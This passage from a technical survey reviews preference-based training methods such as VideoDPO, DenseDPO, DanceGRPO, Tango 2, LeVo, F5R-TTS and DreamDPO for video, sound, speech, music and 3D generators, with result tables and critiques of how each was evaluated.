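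These limits favoured offline DPO at first, but generating the pairs still takes a lot of computation. Generating four CogVideoX clips for each of 10,000 prompts would take about 6,100 GPU hours, before anyone judged them. Many comparisons then produce no usable label. In *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025), people compared 30,000 pairs of clips, and only about 10,000 pairs had a clear winner.

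Image reward models are a poor substitute for human judges of video because they score single frames and miss flicker or jerky movement. Zhang, Wu and colleagues generated eight clips for each of about 100 prompts and asked trained annotators to pick the best. Two image reward models, HPSv2 and ImageReward, ranked the annotators' choice first 25% and 14% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. VideoScore, a model built to assess videos, reached 41%.

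### VideoDPO and its combined score

In *VideoDPO*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) labelled their preference pairs with OmniScore, an automatic score that combines the quality of individual frames, the consistency and movement between frames, and the match with the prompt. These qualities correlate only weakly, so a clip may do well on one and badly on another. When the team trained VideoCrafter2, an open video model, on prompt match alone or beauty alone, its total VBench score fell.

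The team took 10,000 prompts written by users, generated four clips for each and paired the clip with the highest OmniScore with the one with the lowest. Some pairs still differed very little. The training program therefore gave each pair the weight

$$w=\left(\frac{p_{\max}}{\sqrt{p(s_w)\,p(s_l)}}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $p(s)$ is the share of all clips with a score near $s$, and $p_{\max}$ is roughly the share at the most common score. With $\alpha=1$, a pair whose two scores are both ten times rarer than the most common one counts ten times as much. Very high and very low scores are rare, so the formula favours pairs with a clear difference.

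These are the VBench results for VideoCrafter2:

| Training | Total | Quality | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.44 | 82.20 | 73.42 |
| Supervised, on winners only | 78.78 | 79.90 | 74.32 |
| VADER | 80.59 | 82.46 | 73.09 |
| VideoDPO | 81.93 | 83.07 | 77.38 |

VADER, a method from 2024, sends the gradient of a reward model back through the last few denoising steps, as DRaFT and AlignProp do for images. Liu, Wu and colleagues' comparison of the two methods gives VideoDPO an advantage over VADER, because they modelled OmniScore on VBench but tested VADER's published weights, which its developers had trained on other rewards. PickScore, which was not used in the labels or in VBench, was 20.65 before and after VideoDPO.

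The team reports a total of 80.89 without the weighting, so most of the gain would come from the weights. However, the three VBench scores for this run also appear in a separate test with two clips per prompt instead of four. One set may be a copying error, so the effect of the weighting is uncertain.

The higher total also hides a loss of movement. VideoCrafter2's dynamic degree, VBench's measure of how much movement the clips contain, fell from 42.50 to 32.64, while its score for showing the right scene rose from 55.29 to 71.07. The dynamic degree rose slightly on T2V-Turbo and by more than seven points on CogVideo, so the loss was not inevitable.

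### VideoAlign's separate rewards

A combined score does not show which quality decided a comparison. For the VideoAlign project, Liu, Liu and colleagues therefore collected separate judgements of visual quality, motion and prompt match for every pair of clips. They used 16,000 prompts and 12 video generators to make 108,000 clips, and annotators compared 182,000 pairs. For each quality, the annotators could choose either clip or declare a tie.

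The team trained a reward model, VideoReward, on these judgements with an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B}}.$$

The chance of a tie is 1 minus the two clips' combined chances of winning. With $\theta=5$, the team's setting, two clips with equal scores tie 67% of the time, and each wins 17% of the time. If clip A scores 3 points more than clip B, A wins 80% of the time and the chance of a tie falls to 19%. The ordinary model had often given tied clips very different scores.

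VideoReward scores visual quality and motion from the clip alone, so these scores don't change with the prompt. On clips from modern generators, it matched human preferences in 74% of comparisons without ties. VideoScore matched them in 50%, no better than guessing, although it reached 72% on clips from older generators. A video reward model can therefore become outdated as generators improve.

The same annotators had also rated every clip from 1 to 5. Reward models trained on pairs predicted human choices better than models trained on these ratings, at every dataset size. Xu and colleagues concluded the opposite for Qwen-Image-2.0, but they judged the pictures a generator produced after training rather than the reward model's accuracy.

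For the DPO experiment, VideoReward relabelled the training pairs using the average of its three scores. The team then used Flow-DPO, the flow-matching version of Diffusion-DPO, to train a LoRA for an internal research model. The VBench total rose only from 83.19 to 83.41. The prompt match score rose from 78.46 to 80.26, while the quality score fell from 84.37 to 84.19. Supervised fine-tuning and reward-weighted training both lowered the total to about 82.3.

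VideoReward scored the trained model's clips higher than the original's in 93% of comparisons for visual quality, 69% for motion and 75% for prompt match. These figures are weaker evidence because VideoReward had also labelled the training data, but human raters favoured the trained model too. Training for too long seriously degraded the videos, so the team used a LoRA.

Results for the version of Flow-DPO in which beta falls at high noise levels show that reward scores can be misleading. On a second set of prompts, its clips won 88% of the comparisons scored by VideoReward for visual quality and 91% for motion, but only 28% for prompt match, and its VBench total fell to 80.90.

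The qualities also conflicted when the team left the generator unchanged and used a reward's gradient to steer each sampling step. When the reward covered only visual quality and motion, the clips won 86% of comparisons on visual quality and 93% on motion, but 27% on prompt match. Rewarding prompt match alone raised its win rate to 70%, while the win rate for motion fell to 46%.

### DenseDPO and the bias towards still video

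Current generators make clean slow-motion clips more reliably than clean clips with fast movement. When annotators compare two clips made from different starting noise, they often prefer the one that barely moves, because the other has a distorted limb or a flickering background. Across thousands of such pairs, the preferred clips tend to have less motion, so DPO unintentionally trains the generator to produce less motion. Wu, Kag and colleagues saw this effect in their own early experiments and point to similar results on CogVideoX and VideoCrafter2.

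Their remedy is to compare clips with nearly the same movement. They take a real video $x$ and make two noisy copies of it,

$$x_\eta^{A}=(1-\eta)x+\eta\epsilon^{A},\qquad x_\eta^{B}=(1-\eta)x+\eta\epsilon^{B},$$

with the noise level $\eta$ between 0.65 and 0.8. The generator then denoises both copies. The early denoising steps determine the overall movement, and starting from a partly noisy video skips them. Both clips therefore follow the movement of the real video but differ in details such as hands and faces. Skipping these steps also saves roughly 20% to 35% of the sampling.

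Such similar pairs contain less variety. With one label per pair, they preserved more movement than ordinary DPO but gave lower visual quality and a weaker match with the prompt. DenseDPO gets more information from each pair by dividing the five-second clips into one-second segments and labelling each segment separately. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\sum_f l_f\,(D_f^{A}-D_f^{B})\Big).$$

Here $D_f$ is the trained model's error on segment $f$ minus the reference model's. The label $l_f$ is $+1$ if clip A is better in that one-second segment and $-1$ if clip B is. Suppose A is better for the first three seconds, but its bicycle loses a wheel in the fourth. Ordinary DPO would train the generator towards all of clip A, including the missing wheel, whereas DenseDPO favours B for the fourth second. In more than 60% of the labelled pairs, each clip was better in at least one segment.

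The team trained an in-house flow-matching model and tested it on 419 prompts that called for human movement. The dynamic degree score comes from VBench, and the other two scores come from VisionReward, a video reward model.

| Training | Dynamic degree | Visual quality | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.69 | 0.112 | 0.261 |
| Ordinary DPO | 72.55 | 0.172 | 0.355 |
| Matched clips, one label per pair | 79.95 | 0.152 | 0.347 |
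| DenseDPO | 84.73 | 0.179 | 0.359 |

In a human study, DenseDPO also beat ordinary DPO on movement and roughly equalled it on the other qualities. It used 10,000 labelled pairs instead of 30,000, but annotation took about as long because people had to judge each second of video. When the team merged each pair's segment labels into one by majority vote, DenseDPO lost most of its advantage over training on matched clips with a single label per pair. The detail of the labels therefore explains the improvement better than more careful annotation does.

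Automatic judges also do better on short segments. OpenAI's o3 model agreed with people on 53% of the five-second pairs when it judged whole clips, and on 71% when it judged each second separately and its majority vote was used. DenseDPO trained on o3's labels came close to its results with human labels, but it used 5.5 times as many videos. Label accuracy mattered more than quantity. Halving the number of human labels lowered the visual quality score on another set of prompts from 0.376 to 0.305, while reversing 40% of the labels lowered it to 0.250.

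### Making losers from real videos

Cheng and colleagues' method, Discriminator-Free DPO, builds preference pairs without generating videos or judging them. In each pair, a real video is the winner and a damaged copy of it is the loser. The method damages the copy by reversing it, shuffling short blocks of frames, blurring it, shifting its colours or adding noise. Both clips show the same scene, so they differ only in the damage. The total loss also includes an ordinary denoising term on the real video, which keeps the generator close to real footage.

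The team trained the 2-billion-parameter version of CogVideoX using a public collection of 5 million captioned videos. Thirty people then rated clips from 1 to 5. The average rating rose from 3.12 to 3.82, compared with 3.27 after supervised fine-tuning alone. Motion improved most, from 2.32 to 3.93. In the team's examples, damaging only the frame order led to smoother movement but a blurry picture, while damaging only the picture led to clearer video but left impossible leg movements. Combining both kinds of damage worked best.

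The study did not include DPO on generated pairs, so it does not show whether damaged copies are better training data or only cheaper. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits imitate a generator's real mistakes imperfectly. For example, a generator seldom plays an entire scene backwards.

### OnlineVPO's fresh pairs

Zhang, Wu and colleagues instead used online DPO, generating new clips at every update despite the extra computation, with VideoScore as the judge. Every 200 updates, they copied the current model into the reference model. To limit the computation, they trained on 34-frame clips at 240p.

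The base model was Open-Sora 1.2, with these results on VBench:

| Training | Dynamic degree | Consistency of the subject | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 95.35 | 52.74 |
| ReFL with VideoScore | 40.0 | 96.59 | 51.84 |
| DPO on stored pairs | 28.0 | 97.07 | 53.28 |
| DPO on fresh pairs | 43.0 | 97.58 | 55.37 |

Both DPO runs used VideoScore's rankings, but only the run with stored pairs produced videos with much less movement. Even with fresh pairs, CogVideoX-2B's videos lost movement, and their dynamic degree fell from 55.55 to 39.39.

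The choice of reward also had a large effect. The run in the table rewarded temporal consistency. Rewarding movement instead raised Open-Sora's dynamic degree to 57.0 but lowered its subject consistency to 92.09, below the original model's. Online training cannot correct a reward that favours the wrong quality or no longer matches human judgement, as is the case with VideoScore on modern clips.

### DanceGRPO on HunyuanVideo

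In 2025, Xue and colleagues applied DanceGRPO, their group-based reinforcement learning method, to HunyuanVideo, an open model from Tencent. They used 64 H800 GPUs, twice as many as for their flow-matching image models, and more than 10,000 prompts. To save computation, they trained on clips of 480 × 480 pixels. As with images, the clips in a group shared their starting noise, because using different noise for each clip led to instability and reward hacking.

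Of the three video reward models tried, VideoScore gave unstable rewards and VisionReward was inaccurate on individual qualities. VideoReward was chosen, but without its score for how well a video matches its prompt, which was also unstable.

| VideoReward score | Before | After | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 4.51 | 7.03 | Yes |
| Motion quality | 1.37 | 3.85 | Yes |
| Match with the prompt | 1.75 | 1.59 | No |

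The team describes the first two gains as 56% and 181%. These percentages mean little, because VideoReward learns only from differences between scores, so its zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every motion score would not change any predictions, but would reduce the 181% gain to 22%. In points, the two gains are almost the same, at 2.52 and 2.48.

The gains are also in the scores that the generator was trained to raise, and the one quality left out of training got slightly worse. Human artists, who provide more independent evidence, consistently preferred the trained model's videos on 200 prompts. The experiment shows that online reinforcement learning can work on a large video model, but not that it works better than DPO, because Xue and colleagues compared the two methods only on Stable Diffusion.

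They also trained SkyReels-I2V, which turns a still picture into a video. The picture largely determines the visual quality and content, so they rewarded only motion, and the motion score rose by 91%.

Later work has tried to make training more efficient. Euphonium uses a reward model that can score unfinished clips, and adds that model's gradient to every sampling step to guide the generator. According to Liu, He and Li's survey, this made text-to-video training converge 1.66 times as fast. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested OP-GRPO, which reuses good samples from earlier rounds, on images and on written text in clips from the open model Wan2.1.

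### Rewards for physics and geometry

A generated clip can look sharp and smooth but still show physically impossible motion, such as a ball passing through a table. VideoReward's motion score covers some of these faults because it is trained on human judgements of whether movements and changes of shape look realistic, but it does not calculate forces or collisions.

Real footage is another source of information because its physics is always correct. *Hierarchical Fine-grained Preference Optimization for Physically Plausible Video Generation* (2025) builds on this idea with a method called PhysHPO. According to the survey *Video Generation Models* (2026), PhysHPO compares videos at several levels of detail instead of giving each pair a single label. PhysHPO also automatically selects high-quality real videos from large collections for training. As with photographs in image DPO, the generator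 may learn the look of real footage along with its physics.

Geometry is easier to check by calculation. If a camera moves through a scene in which nothing else moves, the same point appears at position $p$ in one frame and $p'$ in another. For every such point, the two positions must satisfy

$$p'^{\top}Fp=0,$$

where the matrix $F$ depends on the camera and its movement but is the same for the whole scene. A program can track many points, find the $F$ that fits them best and use the remaining error as a penalty. A door that slides along the wall as the camera passes would usually increase the error.

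This check does not apply to people or objects that move on their own. It would also reward a frozen clip, because if no point moves, some choices of $F$ satisfy the equation exactly. A geometry reward therefore needs to be combined with a reward for movement, or it will strengthen the bias towards still video.

### Comparing results across papers

The published gains do not provide a ranking of the methods, because the experiments used different models, data and judges.

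| Method | Base model | Training data | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoDPO | VideoCrafter2 and two others | 10,000 pairs labelled by OmniScore | VBench |
| Flow-DPO | Kuaishou research model | Pairs from 12 generators, labelled by VideoReward | VBench, VideoReward, human raters |
| DenseDPO | In-house model at Snap | 10,000 pairs with a label for each second | VBench, VisionReward, human raters |
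| Discriminator-Free DPO | CogVideoX-2B | Real videos and damaged copies | 30 human raters |
| OnlineVPO | Open-Sora 1.2, CogVideoX-2B | New pairs at every update | VBench, 10 human raters |
| DanceGRPO | HunyuanVideo | Over 10,000 prompts, without stored pairs | VideoReward, human artists |

The same measure can give different results for the same model. Liu, Wu and colleagues report a dynamic degree of 42.50 for the original VideoCrafter2, while Zhang, Wu and colleagues report 50.00. This 7.5-point gap is three quarters as large as the drop VideoDPO caused. A fair test would train one base model with each method, allow each the same number of GPU hours, including those for making the pairs, and have people judge motion separately from picture quality.

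### What large video systems use

As an example of DPO in video generation, Cheng and colleagues cite the technical report on Step-Video-T2V, a large open video model that the Chinese company StepFun published in 2025.

Several of the experiments also came from companies with their own video products. Members of Kuaishou's Kling team worked on VideoAlign, and ByteDance researchers worked on OnlineVPO and DanceGRPO. But the VideoAlign team trained a research model, and the ByteDance researchers trained open models, so their papers do not show how either company tunes its commercial generators.

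By October 2026, *Video Generation Models* still listed instability, high cost and difficulty scaling as common problems of preference training for video. The remedies it discusses include BranchGRPO, an online method in which several clips share their first denoising steps.

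## Speech, music, sound effects and 3D objects

Like image generators, some sound generators are diffusion or flow-matching models that work on a compressed representation, and others predict tokens one at a time. DPO and reinforcement learning therefore need few changes to work on sound. Some kinds of sound are much easier to judge than others, because a program can check whether a synthetic voice spoke the right words but not whether a melody is good.

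### Sound effects: Tango 2 and Audio-alpaca

Tango is a diffusion model with 866 million parameters that generates sound from captions such as "People cheering and race cars racing by". Majumder, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Tango 2*, applied Diffusion-DPO to it, using preference pairs that no person had judged. They produced the candidates for this dataset, Audio-alpaca, in three ways:

- **Repeated generation.** They generated four clips for each of 14,000 captions, either with 50 denoising steps each or with 5, 25, 50 and 100. The clip that best matched the caption became the winner and the other three became losers.
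- **Altered captions.** GPT-4 rewrote captions so that they were partly wrong, for example by replacing the race cars with bicycles. The clip from the original caption was the winner, and the clip from the altered caption was the loser.
- **Altered order.** GPT-4 changed captions that described a sequence, so that a sewing machine started before a man spoke instead of after.

CLAP, an audio-text model, scored each clip against a caption by turning both into vectors and measuring how closely their directions agree. Every pair had to pass checks with two versions of CLAP. In the first check, the winner had to score at least 0.45 and the loser at least 0.40, with a gap between 0.05 and 0.35. The upper limit on the gap removed pairs whose loser was too obviously bad. This left 15,025 pairs, 62% of them from altered captions or altered order.

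Training consisted of one pass through the winners with the ordinary denoising loss, then four passes with DPO and a beta of 2,000. It took about 3.5 hours on two A100 GPUs. At least four listeners then rated each of the clips for 50 captions on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Measure | Tango | Tango 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound quality, rated by listeners | 3.81 | 3.99 |
| Match with the caption, rated by listeners | 3.77 | 4.07 |
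| CLAP score | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Fréchet audio distance (lower is better) | 2.51 | 2.69 |

The Fréchet audio distance, which compares the statistics of generated clips with those of real recordings, got slightly worse. The CLAP score is weak evidence because CLAP was also used to select the training pairs. When Majumder and colleagues left out both kinds of altered caption, the CLAP score stayed at Tango's 0.54, so the deliberately wrong clips seem to have contributed most of the gain in CLAP score. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the supervised pass rather than from DPO.

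Training on altered order had little effect on the order of sounds, and the error rate for event order fell only from 0.882 to 0.870. One likely reason is that CLAP responds mainly to which sounds are present, so a filter based on it would tend to discard pairs that differ only in sequence.

### Songs: three preferences in LeVo

*LeVo* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a song generator with two main parts. LeLM, an autoregressive model with about 2 billion parameters, turns lyrics and an optional style prompt into music tokens, and a codec with a diffusion decoder turns the tokens into sound. DPO changes only LeLM, so it can use exact token probabilities instead of Diffusion-DPO's approximations.

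A song can have clear lyrics but a dull tune, so the team collected separate preference pairs for each of three qualities. They had a language model write 20,000 sets of lyrics and generated several songs from each set.

| Preference | Judge | Requirement for a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate lyrics | A speech recogniser | A gap of more than 40 phoneme errors |
| Match with the style prompt | MuQ-MuLan, a similarity model for music and text | A winner with a high score and a loser at least 0.1 lower |
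| Musicality | A reward model | A gap large enough for more than 80% of the pairs to be correct |

The musicality reward model was trained on crowd workers' rankings of songs for 4,000 sets of lyrics. Applying it to all the generated songs produced roughly 60,000 preference pairs, far more than people could easily have ranked.

Lei and colleagues trained one copy of LeLM on each set of pairs and merged the three copies by taking a weighted average of every parameter:

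$$\theta=a_1\theta_{\text{lyrics}}+a_2\theta_{\text{prompt}}+a_3\theta_{\text{musicality}},\qquad a_1+a_2+a_3=1.$$

If a parameter is 0.20, 0.26 and 0.23 in the three copies, merging them with equal weights gives 0.23. Developers can later change the weights to favour one quality without further training.

| Version | Phoneme errors | Match with a text prompt | Predicted enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
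| Before DPO | 10.6% | 0.31 | 7.70 |
| Lyrics pairs only | 6.5% | 0.30 | 7.72 |
| Prompt pairs only | 10.3% | 0.34 | 7.75 |
| Musicality pairs only | 11.2% | 0.32 | 7.78 |
| One model trained on all pairs | 7.5% | 0.33 | 7.76 |
| Three models merged | 7.2% | 0.34 | 7.78 |

Each set of pairs mainly improved its own quality, and musicality training slightly increased the errors in the lyrics. Merging did only a little better than training one model on everything. (The paper's text gives 7.0% instead of 6.5% for the lyrics version.)

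Ten music professionals also rated the songs from 1 to 5. DPO raised the overall rating from 3.18 to 3.42, melody from 3.71 to 3.93 and accuracy of the lyrics from 3.18 to 3.38. Sound quality barely changed, from 3.93 to 3.96, as one would expect if the decoder stays the same. Suno V4.5, a commercial system, was rated higher overall, at 3.59, but lower for lyrics, at 3.17.

Before LeVo, the MusicRL project had applied RLHF to music, tuning Google's MusicLM with rewards derived from user feedback. Lei and colleagues consider that approach hard to apply to music because annotation takes specialist knowledge and has to cover several qualities. Their method removes the reinforcement learning but still needs a reward model for musicality. Two research systems are too few to establish a general move from RLHF to DPO in music, and later work has used reinforcement learning again. Liu and colleagues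 describe YingMusic-Singer, a singing generator trained with GRPO on rewards for pitch, rhythm and timbre.

### Why speech is easier to score

A text-to-speech system receives the words it should speak and often a short recording of the voice it should copy. Both provide a correct answer to compare against. For the words, a speech recogniser transcribes the output, and a program computes the word error rate:

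$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}.$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words in the text. If the text is "a red bicycle leans against a blue door" and the transcript has "new" instead of "blue", one of the eight words is wrong and the rate is 12.5%. Systems for Chinese usually count characters instead.

For the voice, a network trained to recognise speakers turns each recording into a vector. Speaker similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

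$$\mathrm{SIM}=\frac{e_1\cdot e_2}{\|e_1\|\,\|e_2\|}.$$

A program can apply both measures to thousands of new clips without a human listener. But a flat reading in the right voice can score well on both, and the speech recogniser's mistakes count against the generator.

### DPO for speech

Word errors also make it easy to create preference pairs. *JoyVoice* (2025), a system for conversations between several speakers, generates many spoken versions of a text. Versions without character errors are winners, the rest are losers, and training uses every possible pair of a winner and a loser. If five of eight versions have no errors, they form 15 pairs with the other three. The rule treats one wrong character like a complete failure and ignores how natural the speech sounds.

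Other projects aim at narrower faults. *AlignDPO* (2026) tries to make speech match its text. Its training data includes 3,000 difficult texts with phone numbers, rare words and tongue twisters, each combined with ten sample voices. *EmpDPO* (2026) trains a generator to stress marked words, using 5,171 automatically filtered pairs in six languages. Its 10,000 updates of 32 pairs pass through the dataset about 62 times, more than in the run that badly damaged CogVideoX-2B. But each update also includes 64 replayed clips, a common protection against losing earlier skills.

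Alibaba trained its released Qwen3-TTS system using both human judgement and automatic scoring. According to the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), the team first ran DPO on pairs based on human feedback in several languages, then used rule-based rewards with group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a relative of GRPO that updates the model on whole sequences. A light final stage adapted the model to particular speakers.

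In November 2026, *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* again applied DPO before GSPO, starting from Qwen3-TTS. The GSPO stage rewarded expressiveness, sound quality, correct words and speaker similarity together. Speech developers have therefore adopted the same order as several image laboratories, DPO and then online training.

### Real recordings as winners

A speech generator may learn little from a recording of a human speaker, even though such a recording seems an ideal winner. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained CosyVoice, an open speech model, with recordings as winners and the model's own speech as losers.

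| Training | Beta | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.87% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 4.59% |
| DPO | 0.01 | 29.78% |
| APO-zero or NCA | 0.1 or 0.01 | 3.67% to 3.77% |

DPO made the model worse at both values of beta, and severely so at the lower one. APO-zero and NCA, related losses that score the winner and loser separately instead of using only the difference between them, slightly reduced errors at both values.

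With beta at 0.1, DPO lowered the probability of every recording that Vu and colleagues tested, making each sound token about 29% less probable on average. Diffusion-DPO can fail in the same way on images. However, a falling probability does not reliably signal failure, because in some of the team's other experiments it came with fewer word errors.

Part of the problem is that CosyVoice has to encode a recording as its own tokens before learning from it, and the recordings lost most of their advantage in clarity at that step. Encoding did less harm to speech from the stronger Qwen3-TTS, whose error rate rose only from 2.7% to 2.9%. By the same measure, CosyVoice's own speech had an error rate of 4.2%. Vu and colleagues also tried winners that began with the better speech and continued with CosyVoice's own. This reduced the damage from DPO in some cases but did not reliably improve on the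 original model.

### F5R-TTS and online training

*F5R-TTS* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to a flow-matching speech model in April 2025, a month before Flow-GRPO appeared. It changed the network's last layer to predict the mean and variance of a normal distribution for the velocity at each step, whereas Flow-GRPO adds noise to the sampler.

This change required new pretraining, with a million updates on 7,226 hours of Mandarin speech. The GRPO stage was much shorter, at 1,100 updates on 100 hours. Its reward was

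$$R=\lambda_W(1-\mathrm{WER})+\lambda_S\,\mathrm{SIM},$$

where the two weights balance correct words against the right voice. The table compares the modified model before and after GRPO.

| Test | Word errors: before | After | Speaker similarity: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 2.01% | 1.48% | 0.689 | 0.730 |
| Difficult text | 11.48% | 10.63% | 0.666 | 0.711 |
| Noisy voice sample | 2.35% | 1.54% | 0.684 | 0.726 |

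Sun and colleagues used different recognisers and speaker networks for training and testing, so the model's gains did not come simply from fitting one scorer. When they repeated the work with 10,000 hours of other speech, the gains on ordinary text were smaller. They ran no listening test. The reward contains no human preferences, so the experiment supports online reinforcement learning rather than RLHF.

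In *FlowTTS-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) avoided the new pretraining by using Flow-GRPO's noisy sampler, which works with existing models. They trained LoRAs with about 10 million parameters and added a third reward, a network's prediction of how people would rate the sound. Training on a single reward often led to reward hacking. They also found that the reward rose faster when they generated training samples without classifier-free guidance, even though they used guidance in testing. The Qwen-Image-2.0-RL team had reached the opposite conclusion for images.

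The results depended on which part of the system determines the words spoken. F5-TTS produces speech directly from text with a flow-matching model, and its character error rate in Chinese fell from 1.81% to 1.55%. CosyVoice 3.0 first selects speech tokens with a language model, and only its flow-matching part received this training. Its speaker similarity rose from 0.830 to 0.859, but its character error rate also rose, from 1.20% to 1.26%. A version whose language model had been separately trained with reinforcement learning had a character error rate of 0.87% before this training.

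Ten native speakers per language compared 30 samples and preferred the tuned versions of both systems in English and Chinese. Neither *F5R-TTS* nor *FlowTTS-GRPO* includes a DPO baseline, so their gains do not show that GRPO is better than DPO.

DPO has more support in speech than in other kinds of sound, with several independent systems and one major released model using it. But it was never the only method in use. Sun and colleagues note that ByteDance had already tried both DPO and reinforcement learning with PPO in its 2024 model, Seed-TTS. Wang and colleagues object to both, citing PPO's complexity and the cost of DPO's preference pairs.

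### Resonate: from stored pairs to an online judge

The sequence was different for sound effects, where DPO seems to have come before reinforcement learning and so could hardly have replaced it. BATON, which preceded Tango 2, trained a reward model on human judgements but used it only to weight the ordinary denoising loss. TangoFlux later ran DPO in repeated rounds, with CLAP ranking the clips generated in each round. In *Resonate*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe their system as the first successful use of online reinforcement learning in text-to-audio generation.

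Resonate is a flow-matching model with 470 million parameters. Its developers trained it with Flow-GRPO for 1,000 steps, using groups of 24 clips. They replaced CLAP with Qwen2.5-Omni, a general model that accepts sound and text. It receives a clip and the question whether the clip contains the sounds in the caption. The reward is

$$R=\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes})+p(\text{no})}.$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the reward is 0.75. This method's correlation with a set of human ratings was 0.518, compared with 0.472 for CLAP.

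The team tested with the newer Qwen3-Omni to reduce the risk of rewarding a quirk of one judge, but the two judges come from the same family and may share some errors.

| Training | Yes-or-no score | CLAP score | Production quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.651 | 0.458 | 5.923 |
| DPO | 0.676 | 0.462 | 5.924 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.675 | 0.461 | 5.764 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 0.728 | 0.472 | 5.883 |
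| GRPO with CLAP as judge | 0.711 | 0.479 | 6.063 |
| GRPO with Qwen2.5-Omni as judge | 0.737 | 0.476 | 6.064 |

GRPO did better than DPO on all three measures. Even with CLAP as the judge, it achieved about 70% of the full gain in the yes-or-no score, so the new judge explains only part of the improvement. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the sound quality, probably because many of the training recordings were noisy, and GRPO did not fully restore it.

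The DPO baseline may be weak, because Li and colleagues report only one value of beta and do not describe how they made the preference pairs. Their listening test used only ten experts and ten clips. Average ratings rose from 3.44 to 3.86 for quality and from 3.37 to 3.83 for match with the caption, but the listeners did not hear the DPO version. The case for moving from DPO to GRPO in text-to-audio generation therefore rests largely on one research system and automatic scores.

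### 3D objects and the view from behind

A 3D object has to make sense from every side. Generators that rely on knowledge from 2D images sometimes put a face on both the front and the back of a head, which researchers call the Janus problem, after the Roman god with two faces. Each view may look convincing on its own, so a reward model that scores one view at a time can miss the fault.

Preference data are also harder to collect for 3D objects. A person comparing two objects has to inspect each from several angles, and the large public datasets of human preferences consist of 2D images. Developers have responded by training models to score 3D objects, using existing models that score images, or replacing human judgments with geometric and physical tests.

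*DreamReward* (2024) takes the first route with Reward3D, a reward model for 3D objects. The method optimises a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that stores one object and can render it from any angle. A diffusion model supplies a gradient that makes the rendered views more plausible, and Reward3D supplies another that makes them more appealing. Because the diffusion model stays frozen, the method has to repeat the optimisation for every new object.

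DreamReward ranked first against five earlier text-to-3D methods in a human evaluation and on four automatic measures. Neither result is fully independent, because researchers supplied the human judgements and the method directly optimises one of the four measures, Reward3D.

*Nabla-R2D3* (2025) trains a 3D diffusion model with reward models made for images. A program renders the object from several viewpoints, scores each picture and averages the scores:

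$$R=\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} r(\text{view}_v).$$

The gradient of this reward guides the generator's training. This largely avoids the need for 3D preference data, but averaging separate scores does not measure whether the views agree, so a head with a face on both sides could score well. Liu and colleagues list the method under GRPO, while Ma and colleagues class it as a reward-gradient method. The second label fits better because the update follows the reward's gradient rather than a comparison within a group.

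### DPO for shapes and meshes

*DreamDPO* (2025) applies DPO to text-to-3D generation. In one of its procedures, a large multimodal model judges which of two candidates is better, a simpler task that replaces scoring with a numerical 3D reward. The model may still miss faults that are hidden in the chosen views.

Meshes suit ordinary DPO better. A mesh describes a surface as connected polygons, and an autoregressive model can generate it token by token, so every mesh has an exact probability. *DeepMesh* (2025) uses DPO to improve the appearance of its meshes and their topology, meaning how the polygons connect. Tidy topology matters to artists because they have to edit the mesh afterwards.

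*Mesh-Pro* (2026) describes DeepMesh's preference data as artificially constructed. Two later systems, Mesh-RFT and QuadGPT, based their preference pairs on rules for intact geometry and good topology. *Mesh-Pro* argues that all three suffer from the inefficiency and poor generalisation of offline DPO. It proposes an online method that ranks new meshes using geometric rewards. The method is also asynchronous, which generally means that generation and training run at the same time.

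*DSO* (2025) labels 3D objects with stability scores from a physics simulator and uses them to train a generator to produce physically sound shapes. In principle, such scores can supply preference pairs without annotators, with a chair that stands preferred to one that topples. But a solid cube would be stable whatever the prompt asked for, so the training also has to preserve the match with the prompt.

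The evidence for a shift to DPO is weakest in 3D. DreamReward used reward gradients in 2024, DreamDPO and DeepMesh used DPO in early 2025, and Nabla-R2D3 used reward gradients again a few months later. These research systems optimise different things, from a single NeRF to a mesh generator, so their separate results are not a sound basis for ranking the training methods.
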